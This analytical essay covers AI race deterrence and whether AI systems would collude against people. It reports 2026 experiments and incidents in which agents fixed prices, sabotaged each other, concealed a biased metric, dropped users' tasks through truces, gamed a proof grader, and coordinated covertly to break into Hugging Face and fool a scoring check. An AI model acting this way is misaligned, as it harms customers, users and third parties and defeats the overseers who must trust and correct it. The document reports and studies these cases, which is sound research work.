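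The scheme depends on states being able to see how far their rivals have got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and is far easier to hide. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model it had built comparatively cheaply. A state might mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or miss a real one. Spies good enough to follow a rival's progress could also steal its methods, which would speed up the race. Arnold's worry fits the case of Anthropic's unreleased models. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to agree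 on inspections, and think the threat of sabotage would give them a reason to do so.

States also need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a threshold at fully autonomous AI research, where a large fleet of AI systems builds the next generation without people. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, identifies a key assumption in this proposal, that rivals can detect some level of progress in time to interrupt it. If autonomous research led to superintelligence within days or weeks, a state that waited for it to begin would be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the interval at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier threshold. They add that a vague threshold can still deter. For example, it is unclear how much damage from a cyberattack on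 the American power grid would bring a military response, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. But automation at AI companies is increasing gradually, and a developer could go a little further each month without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act.

The threat of sabotage must also be effective. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, that most AI companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Critics at RAND, an American policy research institute, object that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having it sabotaged. If so, it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still discourage a state from using the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection instead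 of research. This is a fair reply if the aim is delay, but in making it they concede that some states might not be deterred. Other states would then have to carry out the sabotage.

MAIM needs AI projects to stay fairly easy to attack, which conflicts with the strong security that a balance among AI systems requires. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile strikes could stop them, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. But weak security would let one developer's AI quietly damage its rivals' models, and let thieves take them.

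Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the forecast behind MAIM into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the challenger. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it carries out sabotage that delays the American project by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The combined probability is about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's judgement, and Delaney had already criticised MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Peter Wildeford. His review is more useful for showing that MAIM depends on narrow conditions. China may not notice in time if progress is very fast, and it has little reason to attack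 if progress is slow enough for it to keep up.

### Striking first

A state that believes its rival is about to win has a reason to attack at once. Suppose it would lose 100 units if the rival won and 20 if it stopped the rival by force. Attacking is then worthwhile if it puts the rival's chance of winning above 20%. Suppose it also sees an even chance that the rival will attack first, which would make it lose 30 units. This adds 15 units to the expected loss from waiting, so attacking is worthwhile if the rival's chance of winning exceeds 5%. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side becomes readier to attack because it fears that the other is about to, even if both would prefer peace. Strategists call this first-strike instability. Foresight Institute stresses that the danger exists even if superintelligence is impossible, as long as an armed state believes that a takeover is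 near.

In the nuclear standoff, the threat of retaliation works against this pressure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the difference formally. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage if it does not, and *I* the cost of the strike. Striking first pays only if victory is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, victory must be worth more than about 12 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, and more than 102 if it has a 50% chance. The threshold is higher if a nuclear war would be worse. In the paper's model of the AI race, *D* disappears from the corresponding formula, so the prospect of a worse disaster does not make the racers more cautious. Nobody can retaliate against the winner, and one side's restraint does not make a catastrophe less likely, because the other side keeps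 racing.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result by assuming that restraint does reduce the danger. In their model, which has not been peer reviewed, two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both. If they consider that catastrophe bad enough compared with losing the race, both do better to pause. The paper therefore differs from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* on whether a state that stops can expect its rival to stop too, or at least to be less likely to cause a disaster.

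In the same model, two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, because a small effort may then decide who wins. The equality that lets rivals restrain each other therefore also gives each its strongest reason to try to get ahead. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less, and a state that can survive its rival's success has less reason to attack beforehand. Two RAND proposals aim to lower the stakes in roughly this way. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

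### A security dilemma played by language models

An experiment in Maxim Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives some idea of how current AI systems handle the temptation to strike first. Copies of one language model played each other in a game with outcomes ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. In every round, each copy chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. A game could last up to ten rounds, but in most versions the players did not know the limit. Chupilkin changed one feature at a time, adding a third player, announcing that there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting the players exchange messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table gives the share of games that ended in an attack.

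| Model | Two players | Three players | Known end | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 42.5% |

The games provide little evidence about coalitions, because the first attack ended the game and no third player could help the victim. Chupilkin also warns against treating them as evidence about real states. They do show that models from different companies can behave very differently in the same situation, and that copies of the same model still attacked each other.

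Adding a third player made war more common, partly because there was one more player who could start it. If each copy of GPT-5 Mini held back half the time, two would hold back together in 25% of games and three in only 12.5%. War would then rise from 75% to 87.5% without any change in behaviour, and the observed 95% is only one or two games more than that. The same arithmetic doesn't account for Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the two-player game but did so in 6 of 20 games with three players. Across all the models, most of the three-player wars involved more than one attacker. The players also wrote more often in their reasoning about the danger that someone else would strike first.

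Announcing when the game would end had the largest effect. All 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first round, and many players reasoned backwards from round ten that they should attack immediately. Real rivals could react similarly when a decisive lead is close, since whoever gains it need not fear retaliation.

Messages reduced the number of wars even though promises were not binding. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round ahead, so that neither had to fear a surprise. In others, it announced that it was attacking. In 27 of the 34 games that still ended in war, only one player attacked, compared with about half of the wars in the two-player game without messages.

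## Whether rival AI systems would join forces against people

Anything that helps rival AI systems avoid fighting each other may also help them collude against people. In games between copies of language models, attacks became rarer when the players could exchange messages. But players who can arrange a truce can also arrange a joint attack on someone else.

Yudkowsky expects rival AI systems to join forces against people. If twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, he thinks the obvious outcome would be that they cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. He argues that if all twenty would gain by cooperating, it is hubris for people to think they can prevent it through clever arrangements.

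### Why unrelated goals leave room for a deal

AI systems don't need to share a goal to join forces against people. Suppose system A's goal is to compute digits of pi and system B's is to plant trees. People control both and are likely to switch them off, which would leave each with a score of 0. A has more use for computer chips and B for land, so A would score 8 with all the world's chips and 2 with all its land, while B would score 2 with the chips and 8 with the land. If they took over and split everything equally, each would score 5. If A took the chips and B took the land, each would score 8.

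A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Two AI systems are not in a zero-sum game while people control the world, even if each system could use all of it, because both could gain by taking it from people. Suppose A and B could overthrow people and then toss a coin for everything. If winning is worth 1 to each system, and losing or staying under human control is worth 0, each would expect 0.5 from the coin toss, so both would prefer it to human control. If the game were zero-sum, B's victory would be worth −1 to A. The coin toss would then be worth (1 − 1)/2 = 0 to A, no better than leaving people in charge.

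Keeping rival AI systems from joining forces would require exactly opposite goals, such as planting trees and getting rid of them. Yudkowsky accepts that systems with such goals might betray each other, but thinks nobody can shape an AI's goals that precisely. Developers could come close by training two systems in a contest that only one can win. But the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), notes that even these systems might both do well if they could change the contest's setup.

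People can offer deals too. Suppose any two of AI system A, AI system B and people could overpower the third and share 100 units. If A and B agree on 50 each, people can offer A 60 and keep 40. B can then offer people 50, and so on. No division is safe from a better offer, so we can't predict from the payoffs alone who will be left out.

Yudkowsky argues that people could not join a coalition of superintelligences on equal terms, because each member has to predict whether the others will keep the deal. A superintelligence could work through the ways another might reason, and cooperate if enough of them lead the other to cooperate in return. People cannot do this with a superintelligence. If they could, Yudkowsky adds, they would not need several systems that check each other, because they could bargain with a single one or build one that they knew would cooperate. *A Common-Sense Case For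 Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares people to one of three suspects whom the police question separately. The other two are friends, and each can guess the alibi the other will invent, so their stories match and the stranger's looks like a lie, even though they mean him no harm.

This part of the argument is weaker than the part about unrelated goals. The friends in the story succeed because they know each other, but two superintelligences from different developers might not. Each would be better at predicting than people are, but also much harder to predict. They might avoid having to guess by reading each other's code or building a joint successor.

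### Programs that read each other's code

In an ordinary one-round prisoner's dilemma, both players attack. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed that this changes if each player submits a program that can read the other's before acting. His simplest example is a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise.

With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other's program attacks and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, which makes the pair of programs what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players don't need future rounds or a court to enforce the deal.

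Tennenholtz also proved that, with any number of players, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. This guarantee does not cover anyone who has no program in the game, and people might be in that position. But the theorem only shows which deals are possible. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, and the theorem does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

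Comparing texts is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two otherwise identical programs would attack each other if one had an extra comment, a note that doesn't affect what the program does. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues avoided this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) by using mathematical proof. A simple program of this type keeps the peace if it can prove that the other program will keep the peace with it, and otherwise attacks. An attacker cannot exploit it, because no program can prove a false statement in a sound system of logic.

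When two such programs meet, each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves this circularity. Under the theorem, a system of logic that can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs keep the peace. If there were a proof of X, both programs would find it and keep the peace, so X would be true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so it can also prove X. Both programs therefore find a proof of X and keep the peace.

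Programs can also simulate each other, an approach that Oesterheld (2018) developed in *Robust program equilibrium*. Suppose a program keeps the peace without checking 10% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When it meets its own copy, the simulated program may start a simulation too, but the chain ends after about ten programs on average. The last one keeps the peace and all the others copy it. An opponent that always attacks gets 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4, which is less than the 3 it could have had from peace. The approach is harder to use in larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that with three players each simulation has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations can grow very quickly. If each program still skips the check 10% of the time, each simulation starts 1.8 more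 on average, and the tenth generation alone averages more than 350.

Reading the billions of numbers that make up a modern AI model reveals little about what it will do. Some researchers have therefore asked how much programs need to know about each other to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), cooperation depends on how similar the programs are, and neither needs to see the other's full code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) varied how much eight simple programs could find out about their opponents in a prisoner's dilemma, from nothing (0) to the opponent's exact identity (1). Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. Programs that scored well became more common over time.

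Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When the programs required 80% confidence, mutual attack was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. When they required 50%, the threshold was 0.07 or 0.14, depending on the kind of information they received. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in this game as a model of collusion, and suggest that developers should control what AI systems can learn about each other. We can learn little about real AI systems from the exact thresholds, since they come from eight toy programs and rest partly on an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs must be.

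Duclaux and colleagues also prove that information about an opponent does not help if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees. The only stable outcomes are then the same as without the information, which in this game means mutual attack. Testing a system from outside has this weakness, because a system that recognises the tests can behave well in them and differently afterwards. This makes it hard for people to trust AI systems, and would make it equally hard for AI systems to trust each other unless they could inspect each other better than people can inspect them. They would also have to be sure that the code they inspected was the code that would run.

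### Building a joint successor

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed another route to cooperation in a 2008 mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* Two companies can trade, but they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has private information. They can merge instead, but the managers and staff of the merged company may pursue their own interests. Two AI systems could avoid these problems by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs and giving it all their information and property. If the pi and tree systems did this with equal weights, the third AI would use the chips for pi and the land for trees, since this gives the highest average score.

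Each system would have to check the successor only while it was being built, which Dai thinks would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. The two could also hand over their property gradually, so that neither would gain much by backing out halfway. Dai concluded that any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily, without a war, until only one was left.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai applied this to Hanson's hope that the law AI systems use among themselves could also protect people. Systems that can merge don't need law to keep the peace with each other, so there might be no such law to protect people.

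No current AI systems can merge in this way, because nobody can specify their goals exactly enough to average them. To build a successor that reliably pursues their goals, two systems would have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* assumes that superintelligences could solve it. Systems that merged without solving it would risk creating a successor that doesn't pursue their goals. The ability to coordinate may also develop gradually, in which case people might see partial mergers before complete ones.

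### Drexler's conditions

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler argues that designers can prevent collusion even among AI systems that nobody trusts. He considers systems that answer questions and propose plans, and assumes that any of these systems might lie to pursue a goal of its own. He lists six conditions that help such systems collude, along with the opposite conditions, which hinder collusion.

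| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one system defects | The plot can still succeed | The plot fails |
| Similarity | Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Any two systems can communicate | Few and limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, with little visible |
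| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

Each condition on the right removes something AI systems would need to conspire. Systems that decide only once cannot later reward each other for loyalty. Limited communication channels make it hard to agree on a plan, and without a shared clock the systems cannot easily act at the same time. A system that knows only the question in front of it may not know there are others to conspire with.

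Drexler argues that developers would choose most of these conditions anyway, because they make AI more useful. Several different systems give better answers than one, and a varied group of critics finds more mistakes. Proposers and critics naturally have opposed goals, and any one critic may expose a lie. Designers limit the connections between components to avoid unnecessary dependencies. A model that starts each problem afresh gives more stable results than one that changes as it goes. A system trained for one task often doesn't need to know about the wider situation.

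The conditions depend on each other. Making decisions one at a time does not prevent collusion if the systems can read each other's code, as Tennenholtz's programs show by cooperating in a single round. Having many systems does little to prevent collusion if a plot needs only a few of them to succeed.

Real products only partly meet the conditions. Many work over the internet, where communication is hard to restrict, and the leading language models have learned from much of the same text. Drexler replies that collusion isn't inevitable if even one arrangement of AI systems can resist it, so describing an arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. He agrees that designers should treat identical copies as one source of information. They could also save a copy's state and rerun it with many inputs, which would make it risky for the copy to lie. Drexler's argument is a good answer to the claim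 that collusion is inevitable, but people choosing a design need to know that their own arrangement works.

### Stolen cookies and hidden assumptions

Christiano's essay uses an example about stolen cookies to show how easily such precautions can fail. Two AI systems each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1. The other system can stop the theft, and if it does, it earns 1 and the thief loses 2. Since each gains by stopping the other, it seems no cookies will be stolen.

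But if each system can commit to stopping the other from stealing only if the other stops it, both will steal freely. Even if the designer rules out commitments, the systems can tolerate each other's thefts when they are likely enough to meet again, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the designer lets them meet only once, they may still cooperate by reading each other's reasoning, by using whatever they can observe of each other as a code, or by knowing how the other thinks. The designer has to find every such route, because any one of them is enough for the systems to cooperate.

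Christiano nevertheless thinks the case for inevitable collusion rests on hidden assumptions, and asks its supporters to state them. One is that each system chooses its actions for their long-term effects. Common training methods don't directly encourage this. They give the system a situation, compare slightly different versions of its response, and adjust it towards the one that scores best there. If another system is stealing a cookie, stopping the theft scores higher than allowing it, so training favours stopping it, even if mutual tolerance would have brought more cookies later. Under certain mathematical conditions, a system trained this way will do almost as well as any fixed alternative would have done in the same situations, which leaves little room for accepting lower scores now in order to collude.

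Those conditions do not hold for large neural networks, as Christiano acknowledges. Training might also produce a system with long-term goals of its own because such a system happens to do well at the task. In 2015 he saw little reason to expect this, but said it would call for a much more pessimistic approach if it happened. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that combining several systems with conflicting long-term goals should be expected to produce only a compromise between those goals. They disagree more about what training will produce than about how systems with long-term goals would behave. Christiano's reassurance applies less well to today's agents, which can work on a single project for days, than to systems trained and used to give one immediate answer at a time.

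### A plot that one system can stop

Suppose a plot fails if any one of *n* systems reports it, and each system reports it with probability 2%. If they decide independently, the plot succeeds with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 67% for 20 systems and about one in 600 million for 1,000. If the systems are copies that always make the same decision, the plot succeeds 98% of the time, however many there are.

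| Number of systems | All decide independently | 10% chance that all decide alike | Copies of four models | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 70% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 22% | 92% | 98% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 10% | 92% | 98% |

The middle columns are closer to the real situation. If a thousand agents are copies of four models, and copies of the same model decide alike, there are only four independent chances of a report. A common influence, such as a flaw in shared training data, could also make all the systems decide alike. If the chance of that is just 10%, the plot's chance of success never falls below 9.8%, however many systems are added. Monitors that share errors have the same problem.

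The plot also might not need all 1,000 systems. If 20 are enough to seize control, the plotters can approach only 20 and keep the rest from finding out, which brings their chance of success back to 67%.

The 2% is an assumption too, and the true figure would depend on what a system could gain by reporting. Suppose a successful plot is worth 1,000 units, shared equally among its members, and people offer 20 units to the first system that reports it. With 20 members, each would get 50 units from success, so a member that trusts the others gains more by staying silent. With 1,000 members, each would get only 1, so reporting is better even if the plot would otherwise be certain to succeed. A reward like the one Brin proposes can therefore be much smaller when a plot has many members. But it works only if the system expects people to believe the report, act in time and deliver the reward. And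 if Yudkowsky is right, superintelligences from different developers might reach the same decision through reasoning, in which case separate code and training would not make their choices independent.

### Weak enough to separate, strong enough to help

When Yudkowsky and Drexler debated this, Yudkowsky conceded that fairly weak systems built with current methods might fail to cooperate with each other. He then asked how people could use such systems to keep stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that these systems can still excel at limited tasks, such as engineering, planning, and testing defences against simulated attacks, and that people could use them to build up the world's defences before the stronger systems arrive.

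Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about whether any system can be both weak enough to be kept from colluding and strong enough to protect people from its successors. Drexler thinks one can, because he regards intelligence as an ability to perform tasks, which a system can have without any plans of its own. Yudkowsky considers AI systems that watch each other especially dangerous, because a system that is good at catching lies must understand minds and deception, which it would also need to do to conspire. He would rather build one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts to think about minds, though he expects that to fail too.

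Drexler's approach also has to be ready before a less careful developer builds a powerful agent with long-term goals. Dai suggests that careful developers might be at a disadvantage partly because an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably cannot merge with one that doesn't, so it would miss out on any strength gained by merging. Keeping systems apart may also slow careful developers down, and if progress is fast, a delay of even a few months could leave them far behind.

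## What AI agents have done when they meet

Yudkowsky and Drexler were arguing about systems that nobody has built yet, but AI agents already meet each other, in experiments and sometimes by accident. In August and September 2026, AI companies and outside researchers published detailed accounts of these encounters. The same kinds of system have fixed prices together, sabotaged each other and reported each other for cheating. Their behavior depended largely on their training, their instructions and the communication channels they had.

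### Sellers that stop competing

A market protects customers only if the sellers compete. Economists model the simplest case as a Bertrand game, in which sellers offer identical goods and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose four sellers each pay 10 per item, and 100 customers will each pay up to 20 for one. If all four sellers charge 20, each serves 25 customers and earns 250. A seller that charges 19.99 instead takes every customer and earns 999. The others can then cut their prices too, and the price falls towards 10, where nobody makes a profit.

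Suppose also that the sellers meet again after each round with probability *p*, and that one act of undercutting ends the high price for good. Charging 20 is worth 250/(1 − *p*) to each seller, and undercutting is worth about 1,000, so the high price lasts only if *p* is at least three quarters. With *n* sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, which is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight. Collusion should therefore get harder with more sellers, which Drexler's conditions also suggest.

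Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price, played by three to eight AI agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

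The agreement on minimum prices is clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers would also charge the same price, just above cost, and copies of one model might independently pick the same price. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but does not report the prices or the number of games. If the matched prices were high, customers would lose as much as they would from an explicit agreement, but courts would have less evidence to act on, since they usually need proof of an agreement to punish price-fixing. That would be a problem for Hanson, who relies on competitors and courts to discipline suppliers.

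Training can apparently create cartels among AI agents and also eliminate them. In Vending-Bench Arena, AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that Claude models in this simulation lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to make Claude harder for hostile agents to exploit. The company left both out when it trained Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

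Anthropic removed both kinds of training together, so we can't tell which one mattered, and the new model may have differed from earlier ones in other ways. The result does suggest that whether capable agents form cartels depends partly on their training. But the training had a sensible purpose, since an agent that does business with strangers should not be easy to cheat. A developer that trains its agents to hold their own against rivals may also make them behave worse.

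### Copies that act alike

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and attacked at the same time, which ruined their scores. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who always act alike get 3 each if they keep the peace and 1 each if they attack, so a player that took this into account would keep the peace. These agents were very similar and attacked anyway, so similarity can make copies act together without making them cooperate.

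Other experiments also show how similarly agents can behave. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on building a computer game, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their version of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, each agent had to make something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures although they could have warned each other.

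This uniformity can do damage even when no agent is hostile. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This was a correlated failure, because the system might have handled one agent doing this but could not handle all of them.

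Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and not all be Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic based another experiment on something it had seen in real use. It told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. The copies did not know about each other at first. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each of several models.

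All the models quickly assumed that the others were deliberately getting in their way, and began to sabotage them. Agents locked each other out of their accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and made harmful code look as if another agent had written it. Opus 4.8 did this too, although it no longer formed cartels in the vending test, so good behaviour in one kind of encounter evidently did not carry over to another.

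Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to stop. The remaining runs never settled. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

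The figure for Mythos 5 overstates how peaceful the newer models were, because the Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating. A more capable agent can use force sooner, and Anthropic concludes that greater capability does not by itself make agents better at getting along.

The truces had different consequences for people. In many of them, the agents removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead settled the matter among themselves with a contest to see which language ran fastest. One agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and wrote in its reasoning that it must not be seen to be looking for one. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for, with no user present to object. This case was harmless,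 but it shows that agents can make peace with each other in ways that go against the interests of the people they work for.

### Cheats and whistleblowers

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026, began as a study of how agents collaborate. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers asked 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Each agent had its own mathematical persona. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, where every accepted proof appeared automatically. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it.

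In the first hour, the agents properly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the grading program that let it redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that it became trivially true. The grader accepted the false proof and the library published it. Agents looking there for good methods copied the trick. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

Nine of the 100 agents used the trick, and five more used it after first refusing. Another 24 refused and protested, and 62 never noticed the cheating. Among the 38 that did, objectors outnumbered cheats by almost two to one. The cheats still won easily, because each problem closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted answer, and false proofs took far less work than real ones.

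This rule also put pressure on the honest agents. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes why some gave in. They saw false proofs pass without penalty, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others kept losing problems to agents that had done almost no work.

The objectors acted without being asked. Prover-beta checked the library, worked out what had happened, told three other agents and announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored order. Prover-rho confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and left. Several agents, including some that were using the flaw, proposed repairs to the grader.

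None of this stopped the cheating. The agents sent their complaints to a feedback address that they thought reached the organisers, but the researchers read the messages only after the run. The agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Even a recipient who gets a report in time may not believe it. In a related test, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent each favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 trials, but groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. So in most of these groups, the agents either didn't mention the decisive evidence or didn't change the apparent consensus with it.

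DeepMind's result qualifies what Anthropic found about copies. The 100 agents shared one model but split into cheats, objectors and bystanders, presumably because they had different personas and had seen different things. Copies may therefore provide more independent chances of a report than we would expect if we treated them as a single decision-maker. According to The Next Web, the same behaviour appeared in repeated runs, but all the runs used one model and one kind of task. Some of the objectors may also have suspected a test. An agent called prover-phi said that the organisers had planted the problems to see whether agents would exploit them.

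### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared internal system, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

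The agents were trying to pass their test. The test's creators estimate that they accidentally made 30–40% of its tasks impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many found the messages that way. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers, so they tried to learn how the program worked and how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was the main motive for the attack, ahead of stealing solutions. The program made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

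The group was very cooperative. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Others sought out agents that were about to finish and pressed them to volunteer. One agent hesitated to give up its remaining time but agreed after others urged it to keep its promise. The investigators noticed no agents leaving the work to others, as self-interested rivals in a coalition might. Cooperation sometimes broke down. Agents ignored each other's requests to wait, and one mistakenly posted a message under another's name. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys to prove who had sent them.

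Anderson reports that OpenAI considers training an important part of the explanation. OpenAI had trained its models to work under a coordinating agent, and this may have taught them to accept assignments from any agent that gave them. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI had not meant to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale. Two different models therefore cooperated in the attack, but both were OpenAI's.

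No agent tried to alert a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent even considered it. Those agents wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed.

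Comparing these results with DeepMind's doesn't show that Gemini is more honest than OpenAI's models, because the agents were in different situations. DeepMind's agents had an official place to complain, and OpenAI's had none that they could see. DeepMind's 100 agents were also all in the same library from the start, whereas an OpenAI agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, but most of the well-behaved agents were already missing from that group.

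According to Anderson, OpenAI also deliberately switched off monitoring systems for the test and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says the models ran under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the protections on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The investigators' remit did not include assessing the safeguards, but they thought the filters OpenAI had turned off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

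The missing monitors explain only part of what went wrong, because some warnings did reach people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused a failure in the shared system. OpenAI paused some tests and replaced the system, which erased the messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had set up message boards again.

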